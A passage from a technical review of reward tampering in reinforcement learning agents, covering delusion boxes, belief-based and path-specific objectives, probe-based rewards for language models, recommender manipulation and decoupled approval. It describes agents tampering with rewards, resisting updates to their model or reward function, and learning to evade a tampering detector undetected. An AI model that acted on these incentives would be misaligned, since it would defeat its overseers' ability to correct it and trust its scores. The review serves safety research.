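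These are informal arguments about agents that no computer could run in full, but the first argument doesn't depend on how the agent makes its predictions. Ring and Orseau add that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not keep an agent from using the delusion box.

Of the four agents, the reward-maximizing one receives its reward through a separate channel, so it can deceive its reward function and still perceive the world. The goal-seeking and predicting agents have to overwrite their observations, which blinds them. The difference matters when something in the environment could alter the agent's program. A reward-maximizing agent with a working box has no more reward to gain, but it can still lose its program. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose sole aim is to keep its program intact. Because it still perceives the world, it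 can also see threats, including people who might come to remove the box.

### Rewarding the whole history

One remedy is to give the reward function more information. A history-based reward function receives every action and observation so far, so its input includes the moment when the agent covered the lens. Everitt and colleagues use this to argue that a reward function without the tampering problem exists for any task that some deterministic policy can reliably do:

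1. A deterministic policy prescribes one definite action after each possible history.
2. The history lists every action together with what came before it, so the reward function can check each action against the policy.
3. Let the function give a reward while every action matches, and nothing after the first mismatch.
4. The agent then earns the most by following the policy, which does the task.

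In the gridworld, this function rewards the agent only if it takes one step up, then moves right, then stops. Covering the lens breaks the sequence, so the agent gets no reward for the diamonds in the image.

The argument has little practical value because a designer who could write this function would already have the policy and could install it directly. Designers want a reward function that rewards a finished task and leaves the agent to find a good way to finish it. They could instead write a function that withholds reward after forbidden actions, but they would have to list the forms of tampering in advance, which is the patching Demski warned about.

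The argument also assumes that a reliable policy exists. In an unfamiliar or random environment, such a policy usually exists only if observations carry some information about the task. A history-based function also can't prevent reward-function tampering on its own, because the original function no longer determines the reward once the agent has replaced it. Designers would have to combine it with one of the earlier designs.

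### Rewarding beliefs

*Model-based Utility Functions* proposes basing the payoff on what the agent believes about the world. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the states that are likely under that model. Since the model also includes the agent's own sensors, it predicts that a covered lens will show diamonds whether or not any are there.

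In the worked example, the agent knows that covering the lens adds no diamonds to the goal area. It expects a score of 2 if it leaves the lens clear. If it covers the lens, it expects at most 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and less if it then can't find the diamonds, so it leaves the lens clear.

One of Hibbard's examples shows why such an agent also has a reason to keep its sensors accurate. A true-or-false variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent observes the variable through a sensor that it can overwrite, and earns 1 whenever its last guess matches the variable. If it leaves the sensor alone, it is certain to be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it always overwrites the sensor, it can only guess, and averages 0.5. If the payoff had instead compared the guess with the sensor's reading,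 overwriting would have earned 1 every time.

The agent has a reason to keep observing because its environment is random. In a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model could do as well with its sensors switched off. It would gain nothing by deceiving itself, but it wouldn't maintain the sensors either.

Hibbard supports the proposal with two small examples but no general proof. The proposal is hard to apply in practice because designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They might specify that John Smith should be healthy, and the agent then has to find the parts of its model that represent John Smith and his health. The description may match nothing in the model, or several things. Hibbard (2013) concedes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the design needs an accurate model, but replies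 that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways, like a person who tries to dry their hair with a pistol.

### When the model changes its encoding

Changing the agent's predictive model can make its rewards wrong, even if the new model is just as accurate. Everitt and colleagues describe the agent's beliefs at each step as a belief state Bₜ, a list of numbers that the model Mₜ produces from the history. The reward R(Bₜ; Θ) is right only if the reward function interprets each number correctly, and two equally good models may arrange the numbers differently.

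Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the object in the goal area is a diamond and not a rock. One model lists the diamond first, as (0.9, 0.1), and another lists the rock first, as (0.1, 0.9). The reward function subtracts the second number from the first.

| What the agent believes | Score with the first model | Score with the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% likely a diamond | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |
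| 90% likely a rock | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

The agent brings diamonds with the first model and rocks after a switch to the second, although neither the world nor the reward function has changed. The agent might cause such a switch, but so might engineers who retrain the model to improve its predictions.

A TI-considering agent foresees this. It scores the future with the beliefs that its present model M₁ would form, but the next model will guide its next action. This opens the path

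A₁ → M₂ → A₂ → B₃ → R₃.

The agent can therefore gain by preserving its predictive model, much as it gained by preserving its reward function. If an update in the worked example would reverse the order of the numbers before the second move, the agent expects to collect three rocks, worth −3 by its current reading, instead of two diamonds worth 2. It would give up as much as 5 units of reward to stop the update. It would have no reason to stop it if someone adjusted the reward function to the new order at the same time.

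This incentive can make the agent resist its own improvement. *Model-based Utility Functions* points out that an agent can't recognise a more accurate model from its current model's predictions, and has to compare both models with past observations. An agent that judged an update only by its current model's predictions would notice the risk to its goal but miss the gain in accuracy.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current model will guide all its later actions, which removes the arrow from M₂ to A₂. It then has no incentive to influence the model, as long as the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent must also assume that its later selves won't treat their new models as evidence about the world. Otherwise, it might change a model to obtain information.

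Such an agent accepts retraining, but it also accepts a reversed encoding and then collects the rocks. After each update, designers have to check that the reward function still interprets the belief states correctly, for example by testing it on situations whose contents they know.

### Misread beliefs and invisible success

If the agent leaves its model alone, the relationship between the world and its belief states stays stable, so a reward function could in principle learn to interpret those states. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether it will do so accurately. If it doesn't, the agent can exploit the errors by seeking out belief states that the reward function misinterprets. For example, an agent might fill the goal area with glass copies of diamonds, correctly perceive that they are glass, and still score highly because the reward function interprets that belief as "diamonds".

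A second problem arises when no future observation will reveal whether the task has succeeded. Suppose the designers want diamonds left in a vault that nobody will ever open. The agent may have observed itself putting them there, in which case its history contains the evidence. But training a model to predict future observations does not encourage it to retain that evidence, because those observations will be the same whether the vault is full or empty. A history-based reward function could still use the evidence, but the beliefs available to a belief-based one might not include it.

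The gridworld avoids this problem because the lens starts clear, and trying to add a fifth picture to the four-tile view removes all the pictures. The agent may therefore see the real diamonds again, so its model has to keep track of them to predict what it will see. In other tasks, designers can reward the agent only when the history shows that it succeeded. The agent then has a reason to produce evidence of success, perhaps by opening the vault, if the task allows it.

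### Rewards read from language models

In 2026, several teams trained language models on rewards computed from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They usually used a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the activations, for example, the probability that a statement is false.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. A larger model with web search labelled examples, and the researchers trained probes to reproduce its labels. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims. The model could then maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and another set of probes rewarded retractions and corrections that fixed the error. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, and the probes were about 90 times cheaper to run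 than the larger model.

Only 10 of the 58 percentage points in that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which improved what it wrote next, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The 58-point reduction also depends on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

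During training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains models to write practice tasks, does the same so that the reward depends on the task rather than on the trained model's changing activations. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a frozen model for its reward probe, whose labels cost about $2.43.

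Freezing the copy fixes the encoding, which solves the problem of the reversed numbers. But the reward then depends on what the copy believes after reading the text, and the model in training may know more than the copy does. If the model learns to write falsehoods that the copy believes, it will earn reward for them. A frozen copy therefore works more like a separate sensor than like the agent in Hibbard's proposal, whose own beliefs determine its payoff.

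*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares this with using probes that read the model's activations during training. A model trained this way can improve its score by writing different text or by changing its activations for the same text. The second resembles tampering with the predictive model, although the training algorithm does it without the model planning it. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments, probe-based penalties suppressed reward hacking and preserved honest performance. When the training algorithm could adjust the activations directly to improve the probe's score, the original probe became much less reliable, even though the hacking had stopped. A newly fitted linear probe could still detect hacking.

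In a separate test on harmful answers, a frozen copy of the initial model led to less harmful answers than the continually updated probes tested, at the same level of usefulness. It also left the trained model easier to monitor.

In their experiments, image classifiers had to identify birds without relying on the background, and the researchers penalized any use of the direction in the activations that represented the background. During training, the network began to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recomputing the direction every 50 training steps raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from about 85% to 95%. In another run, they used a standard method to erase information about the background from one layer. A refitted linear probe then scored 0.59 at detecting it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a nonlinear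 probe scored above 0.98. The information was still there in a form the linear probe couldn't detect, and linear probes could detect it again within two layers.

These penalties were applied in supervised training and were not rewards for an agent that plans, so the results are evidence only about whether encodings stay readable. The change can also be small. When Fel and colleagues trained a language model not to learn excessive agreement with users, the original direction's score for detecting that agreement fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted probe's score stayed at 1. This team and Prasad and colleagues both work at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting models' activations, and share several members, so their results are not independent.

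## Removing chosen causal paths from the objective

Designers may want to remove a recommender system's incentive to change its users' opinions for the same reasons they would remove an agent's incentive to rewrite its reward function. Farquhar and colleagues offer one method for both cases. The designers choose the part of the world that the agent shouldn't use to reach its goals, then score each action as if it had no effect on that part, while still counting its other effects.

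### Delicate and stable states

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if its reward is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are one example. Designers may be unable to rank beliefs from better to worse, or may think it wrong to try. In other cases they know what they want but can't enforce it. For example, a reward function that penalizes tampering may stop doing so once the agent tampers with it. The law may also forbid the influence, as when a trader deliberately moves the price of an asset.

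Farquhar and colleagues remove the agent's reason to influence the delicate state, whereas the usual response is to write a better reward function. The agent then tries neither to improve the state nor to keep it constant.

This is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. Similarly, a program that makes users type a confirmation before it deletes their files prevents accidental deletions but does not stop an intruder.

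Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to assume that the program that computes a reward is stable, because designers can isolate it from the agent's ordinary work. They suggest the same for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides. They know of no general way to prove that a system is stable, although a single harmful example is enough to show that it isn't.

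### Ignoring one channel

In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor (2016) formalized an earlier version of the idea, which she credits to Chris Olah. Suppose C is the reward signal an agent receives and B is the source code that determines it. The agent should choose its action to increase C, but ignore any effect the action has on C through changes to B.

Taylor's rule uses two separate draws of the agent's action. The first comes from a probability distribution d and determines B. The second comes from a distribution d′ and, together with that value of B, determines C. The agent's score is

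v(d′; d) = E[U(C)], with B caused by the first action and C by B and the second action.

A distribution d is optimal if no d′ scores higher against d than d does. The agent's expectations about B therefore match its real behaviour, but it gets no credit for changing B.

A commenter on Taylor's post gives an example. The agent writes 0 or 1, and an opponent sees the digit and copies it. The agent scores a point if the two digits differ, so it can never score. Under Taylor's rule, it should pick a digit at random, and it values this at 0.5 because it treats the opponent's digit as independent of its own.

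What the agent expects can differ greatly from what it gets. In one of Taylor's games, the agent can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press a shutdown button or destroy the button on each of ten steps. A human presses the button when there are eight paperclips. If nobody presses it, the agent scores a point for each paperclip. Otherwise, it scores a point for each step it spends shut down.

Another commenter calculated that the agent should keep making paperclips with probability 5/9 and shut down at once with probability 4/9. The agent values each option at about 5.6 because it assumes a 5/9 chance of a press either way. The human actually presses the button only if the agent keeps making paperclips. In that case the agent scores 2 for its last two steps, and it scores 0 if it shuts down at once, so it averages about 1.1. Making seven paperclips and stopping would score 7, but only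 because the human would then have no reason to press the button, and the rule ignores that effect.

The rule can also make an agent ignore useful evidence. Suppose a coin toss determines whether someone will press a button. The agent sees the coin and then makes either a paperclip, worth 3 only if the button is pressed, or a staple, worth 2 only if it isn't. The agent would average 2.5 if it chose based on the coin. But the first draw in Taylor's rule tosses the coin again, so the agent assigns a press a 50% chance whatever it saw. It therefore always makes paperclips and averages 1.5.

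*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, an early reply, proposes a fixed distribution for the first draw rather than an optimized one, so the agent no longer has to find a strategy that is optimal against itself. However, the fixed distribution may be a poor guide to what will happen. If it consists of random actions that would never lead anyone to press a shutdown button, the agent will be confident that nobody will press it and won't check.

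A later commenter found a more serious flaw in the reply's formula, which treats the button's state as evidence. The agent could enter a lottery and arrange for the button to be pressed if it loses. Conditioning on the button being unpressed then implies that the agent has won. Taylor's rule avoids this by setting the value of B directly, which provides no evidence about what caused it. A reviewer should check that an implementation sets B this way.

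### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues extend the idea to many steps. They divide the state at each step into a robust part Sₜ, which the agent may use freely, and a delicate part Zₜ. In the ordinary diagram, both Sₜ and the action Aₜ have arrows into Zₜ₊₁. The path-specific objective removes these arrows from the present step onwards, but keeps the arrows from the delicate state to rewards and the robust state.

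To evaluate a possible action a, the agent

1. works out the values Z(ā) that the delicate state would take if it chose a default action ā instead;
2. predicts the rest of the episode if it takes a and then follows the policy it currently expects to use, but with the delicate state set to Z(ā) throughout; and
3. adds up the rewards, V(a) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + … + Rₘ | a, later policy, Z = Z(ā)].

The agent takes the action with the highest V and recalculates at the next step. There is now no path from the action to the delicate state, so by the path test, the agent has no control incentive on that state.

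Both worlds in this definition have the same chance events. In the coin example, an agent that had seen heads would still assume the coin landed heads when working out what would follow the default action, and would choose correctly.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to supply the value of the delicate state: simulate a default policy, assume a natural drift, or freeze the state at its present value. In the worked example, the delicate state is the pair of signs in the reward function, which start at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Suppose the default policy walks to the user, and the assumed drift gives an 80% chance that the user corrects the signs before the second move.

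| How designers supply the signs | Pass the user | Go round the user | Set both to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Assumed drift | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Frozen state | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Under the assumed drift, the agent expects to collect diamonds if the user has corrected the signs and rocks if not, so passing the user is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. In every row, the moves differ only in their half-point deduction. Whichever signs the designers supply, the agent passes the user because that route loses the fewest points.

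Farquhar and colleagues consider the default policy the most principled choice, but using it requires a good simulation of the whole system. An assumed drift requires only a rule for how the delicate state usually changes. Freezing requires only a record of the state, and works best if the state would have changed little anyway. All three remove the control incentive even if the value they supply is inaccurate, because that value doesn't depend on the agent's action. An inaccurate value can still lead the agent to choose badly, as when the TI-ignoring agent fetched a cart for rocks it would never collect.

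### Earlier designs as special cases

Many earlier proposals supply the value of a delicate state in one of these ways. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of users' original opinions instead of real clicks, which freezes the opinions in the objective. Counterfactual reward functions treat the implemented reward function as the delicate state and use a default policy to supply its value. Decoupled approval, the subject of the next section, also uses a policy, but it takes a separate sample from the agent's own policy.

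Context swapping, a 2020 method by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, repeatedly moves a group of learning systems between separate populations of users, so a system that changes its users' tastes usually leaves the benefit to another system. This weakens the incentive to change users' tastes but doesn't remove it, because each system eventually returns to the same users.

Farquhar and colleagues class current-reward optimization as a frozen-state design but don't say whether they mean the TI-considering or the TI-ignoring agent. Their formula matches the TI-ignoring agent. It freezes the signs everywhere in the calculation, including where they determine the second move, so the agent expects to keep collecting rocks after passing the user. The bottom row of the table therefore has the same totals as the TI-ignoring agent.

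The TI-considering agent freezes the signs when it scores the future, but the real signs still determine its second move, so it has an incentive to preserve its reward function. Freezing a delicate state only when calculating rewards may therefore produce an agent that protects that state from change.

### Barging someone into a river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path always gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can barge the person into the river, which gives no reward, and then take the short path. The person's position is the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues compare agents using a corrected score that subtracts 11 for barging. The agents never see this score.

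| Agent | Reward | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent treats the person's position as fixed, so it predicts that the short path would still be blocked even after barging, and it takes the long one. Its low reward is intended, because the reward function leaves out the harm to the person.

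In the last row, the agent acts at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. It then freezes the new position, finds the short path clear and takes it. The payoffs imply an average reward of 1.30 if a random action can be the one the agent intended and 1.45 if it can't, so the published 1.43 may come from a limited number of simulated runs. Under the second assumption, an agent that always chose the long path would have a corrected score of only about 0.45, because it would be penalized for the accidents without benefiting from the clear path.

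This flexibility depends on freezing the person's current position. An agent that froze the position from the start of the episode would keep treating the short path as blocked. The objective also gives the agent no reason to pull the person out of the river, even if the game allowed it.

### A simulated recommender

In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used Krueger and colleagues' simulation of content recommendation. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and a recommender receives a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click visit more often, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Twenty recommenders learn in parallel, and every ten steps the best replace the worst. This selection can favour recommenders that make their users' tastes more predictable.

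Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because a recommender may reasonably earn loyalty through good service. They then changed the score used for selection in three ways. The first version used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, the second assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic would gradually strengthen, and the third kept the initial preferences.

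Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the default policy slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy and the growth in loyalty hardly changed. Context swapping reduced drift early on, when it slowed learning, but later improved accuracy and led to more drift.

Preferences still drifted in every version. Even a recommender that chose topics at random changed them somewhat, because users in this simulation become more interested in anything they see. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, so it changes their preferences faster, whether or not it has an incentive to. The preferences are delicate but not stable, so removing the incentive is not enough to protect them.

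### Why experiments can't supply the missing value

Experiments generally can't identify these effects over several steps, because one variable may lie both on a path that counts toward the objective and on one that doesn't.

Suppose a good recommendation makes someone visit more often. More visits lead to more clicks, which count, along

A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃.

But they also expose the person to more articles, which change their tastes. That effect shouldn't count, and it travels along

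A₁ → S₂ → Z₃ → R₃.

The number of visits, S₂, lies on both paths. To calculate the objective, the designers need to know how often someone would click if they visited more often but had the tastes they would have developed by visiting less. An experiment can assign each person to more visits or fewer, but not both. Within a single step, the two kinds of path share no such variable, so an experiment can be enough to calculate the objective.

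Designers may therefore have to use an approximation such as frozen preferences. They also have to decide which variables belong in the diagram and measure the delicate ones, and variables such as beliefs are hard to measure.

### Influence without an incentive

A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a post that criticizes Carey and colleagues' recommender, gives an example where the redesign helps. The system chooses a series of five links, which ends early if the user doesn't follow one. A user follows each link to a cat post with probability 50% and the first link to a panda post with probability 40%. Anyone who reads a panda post then follows every later panda link. Five cat links produce an average of about 0.97 clicks and five panda links produce 2, so a standard system shows pandas. The redesigned system calculates clicks as if reading a post didn't change the user's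 opinions. This gives only 0.66 clicks for pandas, so it shows cats. But if every available post changed people's opinions, the redesigned system would change them too.

Armstrong and Gorman argue in their post that the redesign can fail even when a harmless alternative exists. In their example, a mobile game matches new players with stronger opponents to make them spend more. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive sword may decide that the sword made the difference and buy one, even though a cheaper longsword is just as good and the player knew this before the match. If the matching system has to predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons, it will predict that the player buys the longsword whoever the opponent is, so showing off the expensive sword would not increase predicted spending.

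In a variant of this example, the expensive item is a mace instead of a sword. Seeing a mace in action makes the player overrate it, but also teaches the player how to use one. The objective freezes the ranking but not the skill. In the system's data, everyone who has learned to use a mace also overrates maces, so the data can't show whether skill or overrating makes people buy them. If the system's model attributes the purchases to skill, freezing the ranking makes no difference, and the system keeps promoting the mace.

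The path test still correctly shows that the system has no control incentive on the ranking. The failure occurs because the learned model uses one variable as a proxy for another. Carey and colleagues had themselves warned that removing an incentive means little in practice if variables can act as proxies. Armstrong and Gorman expect the problem whenever a frozen variable and an unfrozen one carry much of the same information. More data may help, but the informative cases can be odd ones, such as an artist who doesn't care which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of everyone on people like that artist.

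In the comments, a researcher who had worked on control incentives agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect, and said the team now preferred the name "instrumental control incentive" to make the distinction clearer. Armstrong replied that the term "side effect" understates the danger, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The mace example supports him, since the player's experience is the same regardless of why the system chose the opponent.

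Designers could also freeze the player's skill, but another commenter pointed out that each additional variable they freeze leaves the system less able to increase purchases. If they freeze enough variables, they might as well choose opponents at random.

Training the click predictor differently also has drawbacks. Carey and colleagues suggested a model that treats posts as independent, or one trained on a single post per user. The commenter with the panda example objected that posts aren't independent in practice, and that using one post per user would discard most of the data.

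### Preferences that change

Another problem with freezing preferences is that people's preferences change for good reasons too. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by giving a person a different reward function in each state of mind, and ask which of these functions an agent should maximize.

In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob rates exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Whenever the system leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. If the system maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them, it will expose him in any task longer than two steps. Over three steps, exposing him each time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving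 him alone earns 30.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences solves this if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep exposing him to conspiracy theories. Even if he returns to his natural state and no longer wants them, it will turn him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the system's record of Bob's preferences would let it respond to such a change, but as long as it keeps him a conspiracy theorist, he will still want more exposure at each update.

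The agent can also work towards lock-in. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who prefers serving dishes to handling onions but comes to like whichever job they do. If the player handled an onion, they would begin to prefer onions and serve fewer dishes. A robot that scores the game by the player's initial preferences therefore has an incentive to keep the player away from the onions.

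Here the player's preferences affect the world through the player's actions, much as a reward function affects the world through the agent's actions. A full path-specific objective would remove this incentive because it holds the preferences fixed both when predicting what the player will do and when scoring the result. It wouldn't prevent Bob's lock-in, where the system exposes him because his present preferences favour it and keeps him as he is only as a side effect.

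Optimizing people's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. Suppose Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that scores his future by this ambition encourages him to write, and he becomes a poet who rates each further step at −10. Using the preferences he would have had without the system doesn't help, because without encouragement he would still have wanted to be a poet. Carroll and colleagues classify Farquhar and colleagues' method as this second kind of objective, based on how preferences would change naturally.

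The two papers define an incentive differently. Carroll and colleagues say an incentive exists whenever every optimal policy changes how a person's preferences develop, even as a side effect. A path-specific agent can therefore have an incentive to influence Derek by their definition while having no control incentive on his preferences. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition partly because many real systems don't appear stable, and they cite Farquhar and colleagues' recommender as an example.

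A default policy of inaction also gives up influence that people might welcome. Carroll and colleagues show that exceptions are hard to make, using an example with the same numbers as Bob's but a different story. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges. Many people would accept the trainer's influence and reject the conspiracy theories in Bob's example, but the two models are mathematically identical, so any general formula applied to them must treat both cases the same way.

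Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious alternative that allows the system to influence a person only if every version of that person that might result would rate its behaviour at least as highly as inaction. In both Bob's and Diana's cases, only doing nothing meets this condition.

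## Separating each action from the feedback it can corrupt

A path-specific objective needs a causal model to determine what the delicate state would otherwise have been. Developers usually train neural networks by trial and error without such a model, and the training feedback may pass through things the agent can alter. Two training methods try to keep an action from being reinforced by feedback it has corrupted. In decoupled approval, from 2020, the agent takes one action and gets feedback on another. In MONA, from January 2025, the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, but that action gets no credit for later rewards.

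Both methods use approval, a judgement of how good an action is that takes its long-term consequences into account. Whoever gives the approval has to foresee those consequences. The agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step, like the agents Demski considered for the hard wireheading problem.

### Judging an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical automated assistant that learns to make its user easier to satisfy, for example by encouraging the user to make a habit of giving high ratings.

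In the model, the agent is in state s, takes an action a and asks the supervisor about a query action k. The supervisor's true approval is δ(s, k). The agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where s′ is the state after the action and c is a function that may corrupt the feedback. In ordinary training, the query k is the action a. If that action inflates the feedback, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it.

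One remedy would be for the agent to describe each action to the supervisor and wait for a score before acting. Tampering would then come too late to affect its own score, but nobody could supervise a fast-moving agent this way. Decoupled approval achieves a similar effect without the wait. The agent draws a and k separately from the same policy π, takes a, and receives feedback on k. The learning algorithm then changes the policy's parameters θ by the rule

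θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇ log π(k | s),

where d̃ is the feedback received and α sets the size of the change. The last term is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make k more likely. The rule is the same as in the standard policy-gradient method, except that k replaces a.

Uesato and colleagues prove that this works for corruption that is additive and independent of the query:

c(s′, k, d) = d + c(s′).

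The amount added can depend on the agent's action, because that action affects s′, but it must be the same whichever action the query concerns. A button that adds 10 to every score meets this condition. Some restriction like this is necessary, because no method can learn from feedback that is always the same number.

### Why the bias cancels

One of their examples has only two actions. The supervisor's approval is 1 for the good action and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives at that step. Suppose the policy chooses each action half the time.

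| Action taken | Feedback on the good action | Feedback on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Good action | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the agent receives feedback only on the action it takes. It gets 1 for the good action and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With separate draws, tampering raises the average feedback on both actions by 5, so the good action still averages 1 more than tampering.

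The same cancellation occurs in the update rule, whatever the probability p of tampering. Let z be the single parameter of the policy, with the good action having probability 1 − p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Feedback on the good action moves z by p times the feedback, and feedback on tampering moves it by −(1 − p) times the feedback. Leaving out α, the expected change is

(1 − p) × p × (1 + 10p) − p × (1 − p) × 10p = p(1 − p).

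This is exactly the change the algorithm would make if tampering had no effect on the feedback. Ordinary training gives

(1 − p) × p × 1 − p × (1 − p) × 10 = −9p(1 − p),

which pushes the policy towards tampering.

The general proof has the same form. Because the two draws are independent, the corruption adds to the average update its own average size times the average of ∇ log π(k | s). That second average is always zero, since making some actions more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount. This holds only on average, so a single update can still be far off, as when the agent receives 11 for an action worth 1.

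### A bias that no arrow shows

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, and found that separate draws were not enough. The policy changes during training, so both draws are usually tampering in periods when it favours tampering, and usually the good action in other periods. Across training, queries about tampering therefore tend to coincide with tampering, and the algorithm credits tampering with the extra 10.

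They corrected this by making larger updates for queries the policy rarely chooses, in inverse proportion to their probability. They then ran each version 100 times on the two-action example, starting from random estimates. With the correction, the estimates favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. Without it, this happened in 15 runs, and with ordinary approval it never happened.

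The path test would miss this problem because, at any given step, no arrow leads from the queried action to the corruption, with or without the correction. The bias arises because the changing policy is a common cause of both draws, so a reviewer has to examine the learning rule as well as the diagram of the objective.

### Blocks that store the reward

Most simulators deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't affect, so they can't be used to study tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulator that instead stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw like any other object. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later one.

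In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple is worth 10 and ends the episode, but it lies behind a door that the agent must unlock by standing on a sensor. The best strategy is to gather the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the value read from the blocks ever differed from the value written to them by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
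|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate measures accidents. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. Among the Q-learning agents, most of the improvement came from judging each action separately, which reduced tampering from 78% to 26%. Decoupling then reduced it to 12%. The agents trained on ordinary approval had no reason to look for blocks. They mostly gathered apples, but tampered when an apple happened to lie close to a block.

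The second row shows what can happen when designers penalize tampering instead. The detector caught every tampering episode by a standard agent in a held-out test set. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling made no visible difference in a second task, where agents had to collect some objects and avoid others. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, while all the approval-trained agents tampered in 1% to 3%. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the approval, which penalized tampering in that task but ignored it in the first. They also generated 1,000 small random environments and counted an agent as successful if it earned at least 80% of the return of the agent that supplied its approval. Agents trained with decoupled approval succeeded in all of the environments, and those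 trained with ordinary approval succeeded in 35%.

These are early results from small agents, averaged over two training runs for most methods in the apple task. A neural network trained on the true rewards provided the feedback, so the experiments don't show how well people could provide it. People would have to judge actions without ever seeing the consequences, and the decoupled agents trained for about 100 million steps.

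### Actions that improve their own rating

The guarantee fails if an action raises the feedback only for queries about itself. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. For example, after an assistant recommends an addictive game, the user might approve of recommending games but rate everything else as before.

Suppose tampering in the two-action example adds 10 only to feedback on tampering. The average feedback is then 1 on the good action and 10p on tampering, so the update favours the good action if p is below 10% and tampering if p is above it. A policy that rarely tampers at first would thus tend to stop, while one that often tampers at first would do so more and more. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a guarantee may be possible when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to later work. The blocks in REALab don't meet the condition exactly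 either, so the low tampering rates there suggest that the method tolerates some departure from it.

Decoupled approval also gives the agent no reason to protect its feedback. If an action corrupts the feedback on every query equally, the update rule neither rewards nor punishes the corruption, and the agent will take the action whenever the supervisor approves of it for other reasons.

### Giving no credit for later rewards

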